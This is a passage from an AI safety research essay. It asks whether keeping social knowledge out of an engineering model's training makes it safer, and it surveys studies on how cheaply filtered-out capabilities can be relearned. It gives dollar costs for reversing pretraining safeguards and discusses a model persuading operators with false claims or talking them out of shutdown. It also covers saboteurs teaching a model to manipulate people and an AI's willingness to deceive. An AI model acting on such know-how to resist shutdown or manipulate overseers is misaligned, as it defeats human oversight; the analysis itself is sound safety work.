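An imperfect layer of protection could do harm if people overestimate it. A developer that trusts domain restriction too much might publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, or check the model's work less closely.

Tse and colleagues warn that common evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even removing all the harmful data does not guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later.

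Psychologists and economists call the general effect risk compensation, which means taking more risks because one feels safer. The evidence for it is mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on whether masks made people less careful. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone who was wearing a mask. But in five of six field experiments, people kept at least as much distance when masks were in use, and the reviewers could not draw a confident conclusion.

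An earlier review by Hedlund found that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises the review as identifying four factors: how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. All four may apply strongly to a developer with a restricted model, because the developer chose the restriction, probably believes it works, may gain users by publishing the weights, and decides whether to publish them.

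*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024) presents a more radical version of the objection, which doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Its example is a rock climber, four feet above the ground and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. If AI is certain to fail, and does more damage the more powerful it is when it fails, then a safety measure that only delays the first failure may also be harmful. Domain restriction could have this effect if it let a developer build a very powerful engineering model without trouble and someone then taught that model about people.

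Cappelen and colleagues discuss several replies, including that safety might improve faster than the danger grows and that some measures make a failure less harmful. They doubt that safety can keep up, partly because every safeguard depends on fallible people and because causing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. The reply about less harmful failures fits domain restriction better. If the engineering model fails while still ignorant of people, it will probably be worse at hiding the failure or talking its operators out of shutting it down. That reply no longer works once someone has taught the model about people.

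The risk of carelessness is a reason to change how developers use the restriction, but not necessarily to abandon it. When deciding whether to publish the weights, a developer could assume that someone will restore the missing social competence, and treat any relearning cost as an extra margin of safety. The restriction would then give the developer no reason to take a bigger risk. The drawback is that the relearning cost could never justify publishing a model, even if experiments showed that it was very high.

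## What it has cost to restore capabilities that were filtered out

Existing measurements of how much training it takes to restore a filtered-out capability cover biology and medicine. In each case, researchers kept one of these subjects out of a model's training data, fine-tuned the model on the missing material, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. None of the studies tested social skill or withheld data about people. Most of the models also learned from plenty of ordinary text, so they began relearning with far more general knowledge than the engineering model would have. The results are still the best evidence of how large a margin a filter can provide.

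### Filtering lasts longer than unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models they had protected by circuit-breaking after pretraining. All had 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 24,000 biology papers like those the test questions came from. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but more slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues estimated their advantage over the circuit-breaking model at more than a factor of ten. They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, while none of the ten earlier studies they list went beyond 3,000.

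The ratio was similar for a much smaller model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. When they left out the articles labelled as biology, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the same model trained without filtering. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, raised this to 92 million. They also made a model trained on all the articles unlearn biology with RMU, a common method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. That model caught up after 13 million tokens, about a seventh as many.

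The advantage of filtering over unlearning can be much smaller if the filter is crude. Rathi and Radford compared several ways of withholding medicine from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. A model trained with the individual medical tokens removed from every document needed 13 times as many. Document filtering is cruder because it has to keep or drop each document whole. If an article on hydroponic farming mentions that salad leaves can carry E. coli, a token filter can remove that remark and keep the rest.

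How badly a model answers questions on a subject is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to relearn that subject. *DETER* compared a medically filtered model with 521 million parameters, to which RMU had been applied, with a model suppressed during pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the RMU model was slightly worse at medical questions. But it caught up with the unfiltered counterpart on medical text after only 0.16 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 1.58 million.

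### Whether the filtered models recovered

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their experiment at 10,000 steps, before the filtered models had recovered the lost performance. In their summary, they report that these models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, described their performance in a separate post as "still well below the no-filtering baseline". Later work does not always describe this result correctly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say that it took up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, and that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

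Training on 300 million tokens of directly relevant papers did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's score, even though that score was low. On the questions that other models could not guess from the answer options, the unfiltered model scored about 43 per cent and the filtered ones 34 or 35, where random guessing would give 25. Other open models of similar size, most of them trained on far more data, scored between 52 and 65 per cent on the same questions. A longer run or a better method might have closed the gap of about nine points, and O'Brien and colleagues expected as much. They claimed only that filtering resists fine-tuning, not that it would withstand any amount of good data.

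Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered capability in their own protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. At every size, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one at predicting viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The range is wide because the researchers tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning.

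They also measured how well the models predict the effects of mutations. Average performance recovered there too, though not on every test. To check whether the recovery was superficial, they further trained the recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart on laboratory measurements of mutations. The two then differed by no more than 0.001 on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks mutations exactly as the experiments do. The recovered models had become slightly worse at predicting non-viral sequences, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap they had closed on viral ones.

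Another of their experiments is more worrying for domain restriction, because it used only data that the filter would have allowed. They fine-tuned a filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, the same training closed 33 per cent. The model had presumably become better at judging mutations in general, and some of that carried over to viruses. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead, so the missing data still mattered. But a customer could partly restore a withheld skill this way without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not regain the withheld knowledge after harmless fine-tuning, perhaps because they were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which has much less in common with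 the withheld biology.

### The cost in tokens, computation and dollars

The studies report relearning in different units. The table converts them using Maiwald and colleagues' assumption that an H100, a processor widely used for AI, costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed. That works out to roughly $3.30 per exaFLOP (a billion billion arithmetic operations). Computation in the other rows is estimated at six operations per parameter for each token.

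| Model | Withheld material used | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost of computing | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, filtered; did not recover | 305 million tokens | 13 | $40 | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion, filtered | under 1.4 billion tokens | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 | under 0.5% |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million, strictly filtered | 92 million tokens | 0.3 | $1 | 5% |
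| *DETER*, 1.03 billion, filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0006 | $0.002 | 0.0005% |
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion, filtered and suppressed | 2.09 million tokens | 0.013 | $0.04 | 0.01% |

Shilov and colleagues mixed the biology text with an equal amount of other text during fine-tuning, so the figures for their computation and share include both. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' run at $50 because they assume a more expensive processor, at $5 an hour. They also treat the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues reported as the total for all four of their fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $100 even at $3 an hour. It seems more likely that 17 hours is the total, since a run of that size should need only about nine processor-hours at the speed the team reached in pretraining.

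These prices cover only computing, not wages, failed attempts or the work of collecting the data. They also apply only to someone who already has the model. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took some 15,600 processor-hours, or about $62,000 at $4 an hour, so the developer had paid for nearly all the computing before relearning began.

### Why the amounts differ so much

The token counts in the table span four orders of magnitude, and model size explains little of that range. *DETER* includes a filtered model with 224 million parameters that caught up after 0.12 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model was about the same size and needed nearly 800 times as many tokens.

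The two experiments probably differ most in what counted as catching up. Both measured it by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested their models on Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the training text, so the unfiltered model had seen roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the same style as the test. The filtered model needed about two-thirds as much to do equally well.

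*DETER* pretrained its models on educational web pages and tested them on research articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Fine-tuning on such articles teaches a model their format and phrasing as well as medicine. The unfiltered twin had probably seen little text in this style, so a filtered model could make up for some of its missing medical knowledge by getting better at the style. The filtered model matched the twin's loss after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel and too little text for most people to learn much medicine from.

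Other results in the same paper support this explanation. The largest suppressed model reached the twin's loss on PubMed, which measures how well it predicts medical articles, after 2.09 million tokens. Even after about eight times that amount, it kept some of its disadvantage on medical questions, doing worse than a model that had only been filtered.

Relearning may therefore appear to take much more training when it is measured by tests of particular facts than by loss on text. Most tokens in an article are common words or follow from the previous sentence, and a model can predict many of these without knowing the subject. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' questions, however, depends on a specific piece of biology. This would help explain why 305 million tokens were not enough for their models, although they also used a different subject and a larger model.

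Shilov and colleagues examined errors token by token to check whether a few very badly predicted tokens accounted for most of a model's high loss. They found that their method had made biology text harder to predict throughout. They still warn that loss may not reflect what a model can do in practice.

The protein models don't fit the pattern. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model recovered its ability to predict the effects of mutations after 5 to 7 exaFLOPs but needed 14 to 24 to match its twin's loss on viral sequences, so loss overstated the compute needed to restore the practical skill. Researchers have to check for each skill whether loss overstates or understates the compute needed, and they can't infer the compute needed to restore social competence from a model's loss on novels.

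### Whether larger models resist more

Rathi and Radford report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Before any fine-tuning, their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure how much training it would take to restore the capability. The corresponding slowdown for document filtering was about 30-fold. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins.

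Filtered models can improve at the withheld subject as they get larger, even while they fall further behind unfiltered models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral mutations, while their models trained without viral proteins gained 0.071.

The papers seem to disagree about how model size affects relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining to relearn what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share, and note the disagreement. Much of it comes from how much pretraining data the models had. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more, as developers usually do when they want the best model for a given amount of computing, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If two models need the same number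 of tokens to relearn a subject, but one had ten times as much pretraining data, its share will be a tenth as large.

A researcher could report from the filtered models in *DETER* that resistance to restoring capabilities stays about the same, grows or falls sharply as models get larger, depending on the unit. Between the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, and the largest, the number of tokens needed for restoration fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. The computation rose about sevenfold, because a larger model uses more of it per token. As a share of pretraining, the amount of training needed fell by a factor of about twelve.

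Some of the disagreement remains when all the results are measured in tokens, because the larger protein models needed more tokens than the smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, since larger models usually learn more from each example. Their larger models did learn faster at each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind their unfiltered twins, and this had the greater effect. In *DETER*'s filtered models, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Perhaps viral proteins share less with other proteins than medical writing shares with ordinary English, so the filtered protein models had less to build on. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for part of the trend.

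A larger filtered model has more to relearn only because it is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. It starts with more ability than a small filtered model and learns faster, so it may need less data to reach a fixed level of skill, even in an experiment where relearning appears to get harder with size. None of these studies measured this directly.

One reader of O'Brien's post argued that a model that reasons well enough could reconstruct withheld knowledge from what it still knows, using general physics and chemistry and passing mentions in news or fiction. The reader thought language models had so far been poor at this but might improve. The experiments can't rule out such reconstruction, because they used small models that mostly did not reason at length before answering.

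### Raising the cost during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false biology, as well as filtering out real biology, would make relearning harder. They had another AI rewrite the withheld papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the fake papers to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the models did better at the withheld biology than before. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well, without giving them any coherent false beliefs.

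Suppression made capabilities much harder to restore than filtering alone did. *DETER* removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. At 113 million parameters, this tripled the number of tokens needed to restore the medical capability, compared with filtering alone. At 1.03 billion, it raised the number about twentyfold, with almost no loss of performance on general text. Performance on biology fell more than on general knowledge, because biology overlaps with medicine.

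The amount needed grew with model size only in absolute terms. The largest suppressed model needed five times as many tokens as the smallest, but they made up 0.010 per cent of its pretraining, compared with 0.017 per cent for the smallest. The researchers also suppressed the largest model less strongly to protect its general performance, so the sizes are not strictly comparable.

The other approach is to let a model learn the subject in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part, which the researchers set to zero after training. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered one, although it had learned from articles on medicine and chemistry. The method slowed training by about 5 or 6 per cent.

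The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part of the model set aside for Spanish, the rest retained only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. Most of what the model had learned from the unlabelled stories had apparently also gone into the removable part. This could matter for data about people, which nobody could label completely.

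*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* uses several removable modules, so a developer can give different customers different capabilities from a single training run. Its models came close to the results of filtering at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. But a developer who uses either method still has the complete model, and anyone who can get that copy, including the developer's own product team, has the withheld capabilities without any retraining.

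### Relative gains and absolute costs

The twentyfold increase in *DETER* raises the price of the computing only from about a fifth of a cent to four cents, and the researchers acknowledge that the budgets are small in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues likewise acknowledged that the 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens in their own result are "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Their most thorough filtering pipeline used about 260 exaFLOPs, some 20 times the computation of the fine-tuning run they tested it against. A developer runs the filter only once and can reuse it for later models, but an attacker can still try to restore the capability with comparatively little computing.

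The ratios still help a developer choose between safeguards. If filtering costs under 1 per cent of the training budget and lasts ten times as long as unlearning, it is the better choice even if neither lasts very long. But the developer can't judge from a ratio alone whether it is safe to publish the weights, because that depends on how much an attacker would have to spend.

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, since it rose with size in their experiments. A rough calculation shows how uncertain this is. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10²⁵ operations, about 1,700 times as many as their largest protein model needed. If relearning took 0.4 per cent of that, the highest share measured for that protein model, the computing would cost about $130,000. If it took the share that *DETER* found for filtering alone, which fell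 as the models grew, the computing would cost less than $200.

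## Whether social competence can be added as cheaply

The estimates of $130,000 and $200 come from experiments on particular subjects, viral proteins and medicine. Social competence is harder to define. People learn it from novels, emails and arguments at work as much as from psychology textbooks, and someone can be very good at it without being able to state any facts about it. The cost of restoring it depends partly on what it consists of.

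### Knowledge, tendencies and skills

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, or general tendencies. They were trying to explain why filtering had kept biology knowledge out of their own models but had worked less well for two other teams, which had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, those teams' filtered models were sometimes more vulnerable to hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tested one team's models. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts full of examples could still elicit harmful behavior.

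Their explanation is that knowledge of, say, a laboratory technique comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Rathi and Radford also found that a model can learn a behaviour without the related knowledge. Models trained without medical text could still learn how to behave when a user asked about medicine.

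Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested how pretraining data affects a model's tendency to behave badly. They removed most discussion of AI, which made up over 9 per cent of the data, and then gave the model scenarios in which an AI assistant could behave well or badly. The filtered model chose the bad option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered one. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1 per cent of the data, had a larger effect, cutting the figure to 9 per cent without any filtering. Most of the benefit remained when the team added such documents only in the last tenth of training. A little extra text can therefore change a tendency a lot, although documents about badly behaved AIs raised the figure only from 45 to 51 per cent.

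A willingness to deceive people is a propensity in this sense. Domain restriction is aimed at the ability, which has several parts.

Facts about human psychology are the part of social competence most like biology. One example is the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them. A filter could remove the papers that describe it, and a short paragraph could put the description back. But a swindler can exploit embarrassment without having heard of the spotlight effect, so keeping descriptions of the effect out of a model may not make it much safer.

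Theory of mind resembles a procedure for inferring what someone believes or wants from what they have seen and said. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes a standard scheme from child psychology with seven components: beliefs, knowledge, intentions, desires, emotions, perceptions, and non-literal communication such as sarcasm and white lies. Almost any story gives practice in several of these. A filter that looks for a few telltale documents would therefore miss most of what teaches theory of mind, even though theory of mind is an ability and not a tendency.

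Persuasion draws on both of these, as well as on fluent conversation and knowledge of the subject. An engineering model would already have some of this, at least when the subject is engineering.

O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is about whether a filter works, not how quickly a model would relearn what was filtered out. If theory of mind is mostly one general procedure, the engineering model might learn it from a few thousand good examples. If it depends on a great many particulars about what people want, fear and find embarrassing, the model might need something closer to the training data that ordinary models get.

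### Training on stories about false beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble when she comes back? The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Children begin to answer such questions correctly at about age four. A second-order question is about where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. Hi-ToM, a test for language models, includes questions up to the fourth order, which involve four nested beliefs.

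In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 3,200 questions of this kind using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. One model with 7 billion parameters improved from 41 to 84.5 per cent on Hi-ToM. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that was among the best at the time, scored 69 per cent. The training took 800 steps on four processors, and the models did no worse at mathematics afterwards.

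Theory of mind may be harder to add than these results suggest, because Lu and colleagues had reasons to doubt that the models were reasoning about minds. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, without reasoning to imitate, worked just as well and brought even a model with half a billion parameters to 81 per cent. Under reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its score while its written answers became 88 per cent shorter. The researchers suspected that the models had found simpler rules that happened to fit the tests.

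Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a rule. When asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a model can ignore Emma and Jack and say where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule alone scores 95 per cent on Hi-ToM, and 99 per cent on the third- and fourth-order questions.

Zhong and colleagues then audited eight popular datasets and found serious shortcuts in four, including both that Lu and colleagues had trained on. The audit also casts doubt on an earlier success. In *Explore Theory of Mind*, Sclar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on stories generated by a program called ExploreToM and raised its score on an older test, ToMi, by 27 points. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in both the stories and the test.

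A better check is whether the training helps on a different test. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each possible combination of three datasets, using 900 examples from each dataset included. They tested the versions on OpenToM, whose stories were not in the training data. All seven scored between 57 and 62 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the original model. Zhong and colleagues made similar comparisons with a model of the same size. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

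| Study | Trained on | Score there | Also tested on | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM | 44.4 to 82.9 | OpenToM | 59.2 to 59.9 |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM, two-choice questions | 27.0 to 91.5 | FANToM, list questions | 43.0 to 40.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | 62.0 to 94.3 | Hi-ToM | 43.6 to 35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46.4 to 89.1 | ToMATO | 67.5 to 70.4 |
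| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46.4 to 89.1 | ExploreToM | 62.0 to 71.0 |

FANToM consists of conversations that characters join and leave. Sarangi and Salam's model became very good at choosing between two answers about what a character believed, but it got no better at listing which characters knew a given fact in the same kind of conversation. On Hi-ToM, their model ended up better at fourth-order questions (94 per cent) than at first-order ones (73 per cent), even though it had never trained on fourth-order questions. That pattern would be strange in a person, but we would expect it from a model that had found the shortcut.

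Training on OpenToM, in which Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts, did improve scores on other tests. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is weak evidence, because that dataset has shortcuts too. The three-point gain on ToMATO, which passed the audit, is more convincing but much smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score by more than ten points, so the training method mattered as well as the data.

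Training carried over more within OpenToM. A model trained only on first-order questions scored 74 per cent on second-order ones, up from 46. Zhong and colleagues also tested models after changing a detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed. The score of a model trained on all of OpenToM by reinforcement learning fell from 89 to 81 per cent. The drop was about twice as large for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

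So a few thousand examples can teach a small model to track characters' beliefs in familiar kinds of stories, if someone has checked the examples for shortcuts. This falls well short of a general theory of mind, and even further short of social competence, because none of these tests involves dealing with a person.

### Predicting what people will choose

Manipulating people requires predicting what they will do, and their choices often follow no simple rule. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data covered 160 experiments, rewritten as plain text, with almost 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 participants. They trained only a small adapter, equal to 0.15 per cent of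 the model's size, which took about five days on one processor. At $4 an hour, that would cost less than $500.

In every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than Llama did. Binz and colleagues report the results on a logarithmic scale. Converted to probabilities, the results show that Centaur typically assigned about 64 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and about 57 per cent for specialised models that psychologists built for particular kinds of experiment.

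Llama was therefore almost level with the psychologists' models before it had seen any of this data. Binz and colleagues say they built on a large language model because it already contained vast knowledge. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version, which performed well on experiments close to its training data but less reliably on new ones. Centaur's fine-tuning data contained about 254 million tokens, slightly fewer than the 305 million O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered biology models. But Centaur started with a great deal of relevant knowledge, while the biology models had very little.

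Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The team plans to add more social psychology later. Centaur also did well in a study that asked participants to predict what other people would do in simple economic games. But predicting choices between slot machines is very different from knowing what will make a bank clerk suspicious.

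Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and so leads away from a unified theory of the mind. That may well be a serious failing in a psychological theory, but it matters less for safety, because a system that predicts people accurately could help manipulate them even if it doesn't explain how they think.

In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach psychology more directly. They used about 12,000 papers to compile descriptions of 244 psychological patterns, including the spotlight effect and traits such as assertiveness. Other AI models then wrote 11,359 scenarios in which several patterns interact, along with conversations that include the characters' private thoughts. For example, an assertive person might speak confidently in public while worrying about the audience.

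After fine-tuning on this material, the score of a model with 8 billion parameters at portraying such combinations rose from 54 to 70, on a scale from −100 to 100. An untuned model four times its size scored 66. On a separate measure of how well the models conveyed each pattern, the small model only matched the larger one.

An AI judge gave these scores, which measure how well a model plays a character. A model might portray an anxious speaker well and still not notice that the person it is talking to is anxious. The experiment is more informative about where training data can come from. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, and Claude wrote the conversations. Someone who wants to teach the engineering model about people could similarly have an ordinary chatbot write the training data.

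### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about influencing real people. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, usually for about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the percentage-point difference in opinion between these people and a control group.

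Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of extra training to make models more persuasive. In the first, they fine-tuned models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The gain was about a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on another 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o.

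This doesn't show that anyone with a small open model can make it very persuasive, because the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The small model did not learn to judge its listeners, since the much larger reward model did that at every turn. This arrangement is closer to the saboteur who pairs an engineering model with an ordinary chatbot than to relearning. Imitating successful conversations, which is what fine-tuning an engineering model on chat logs would amount to, hardly helped. Imitation might help more with a model that started out knowing nothing about conversation, since Llama had little left to learn from examples.

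Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence also raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two prompts based on psychological techniques did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens sympathetically. Giving the model personal information about the listener never added more than a point.

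In these experiments, persuasion seems to have depended more on supplying information than on understanding the listener. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whether or not the claim was true. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Domain restriction offers less protection against persuasion by technical argument than against fraud that depends on winning someone's trust. An engineering model full of facts about turbines might persuade an operator to open a valve by giving many technical arguments, some of them false, even if it had very little insight into the operator.

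The result carries over only so far. Participants were reporting an opinion, which they could change without consequence, and they had signed up to talk to a chatbot. Persuading a clerk to break a rule probably takes more attention to the particular clerk. GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, perhaps because it responded to people's doubts, or perhaps just because it had time to make more claims.

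### Whether a prompt can supply a skill

If somebody could add social competence through a prompt, relearning it would take almost no effort. Prompting worked for facts when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the withheld biology to read. They tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one with it.

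Facts about particular people would work the same way. A user could tell the engineering model that a certain bank clerk is new, works alone on Fridays and is afraid of her manager. The model could repeat this if asked, but it would have to work out for itself what to say to the clerk, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

A prompt can also contain a procedure, such as listing what each person saw and assuming that they believe whatever they saw last. That is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble. An engineering model might do this well, because it resembles working out which computers hold an outdated copy of a file. Zhong and colleagues found that shortcuts are most common in questions that only require tracking such changes. Questions about what someone intends are harder to reduce to a rule.

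The same study also compared prompting with training, and training helped much more, at least for a small model. On OpenToM, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46 per cent when asked the questions directly. SimToM, a prompting method that has the model consider a character's perspective before answering, raised the score to 50. AutoToM, a more elaborate method, raised it to 57, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89. On questions about a character's attitude, the two prompting methods scored 47 and 43 per cent, and the trained model scored 76.

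Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit this. Telling a model to use deep canvassing did not make it more persuasive, perhaps because the model was bad at the technique, though it may instead be that the technique doesn't suit chatbots.

A prompt can also hold many examples. The best of Lu and colleagues' models after reinforcement learning accepts prompts of a million tokens, about the length of ten short novels. A capable model that knew nothing about people might learn a good deal from that many examples. Today's leading models are far more capable than the small ones in these experiments, and they might also follow a written procedure much better. But nobody seems to have tried either long sets of examples or written procedures with a capable model that started out ignorant of people.

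### Improving an ability and acquiring it for the first time

Every model in these training and prompting experiments had already been pretrained on a vast amount of human writing. Llama 3.1 8B, which Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive, was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The 3,200 questions that Lu and colleagues used added to the novels, news and arguments already in their models' pretraining data. Such experiments measure the effort needed to improve an ability that a model already has in some form, whereas the engineering model would have to acquire it for the first time.

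Nobody appears to have published a model pretrained with social content removed, so there is no direct measurement of how hard it is to add social competence later. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists a related experiment as future work, testing which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind. The closest existing models were trained without something much narrower, such as toxic language or discussion of AI, and their training data still included plenty of ordinary stories and conversations.

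In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) studied when ordinary models acquire the ability by giving false-belief questions to copies of the Olmo2 and Pythia models from different stages of training. Models did better than chance only if they were large enough and had a lot of training, and they reached this level relatively late in pretraining. Further training after pretraining helped most on the questions that test false belief most directly, where the character's belief is false and the text doesn't hint at it with a word like "thinks".

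We would expect this pattern if theory of mind takes a lot of training to acquire but little to sharpen. That would favor domain restriction, because the results Lu and colleagues got with little training would then be weak evidence about the engineering model. But ordinary pretraining teaches any one thing slowly, because most of the text is about something else and the model is learning grammar and general knowledge at the same time. Someone teaching the engineering model could choose only the most useful stories, and the model would presumably already be able to read.

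The engineering model may have another advantage, because it already has practice at tracking physical situations. Rivière and Jones found that models usually learned to follow the situation in a story, such as where an object really was, before they could follow what a character believed about it. If belief-tracking builds on situation-tracking, the engineering model has less left to learn. But the relationship may not be that simple. One of the Olmo2 models gave different answers about a character who always knew where the object was, depending on what another character knew.

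Even training on the full range of human text does not guarantee social competence. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models and found that people were more sensitive than the models to what a character knew. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when a sentence began "John thinks" than when it described where John looks. This bias was no larger in people than in the models, so the statistics of language could explain it, but they could not fully explain people's greater sensitivity to what the character knew. A model might therefore easily learn some of the wording habits that go with false beliefs and still be poor at working out who believes what.

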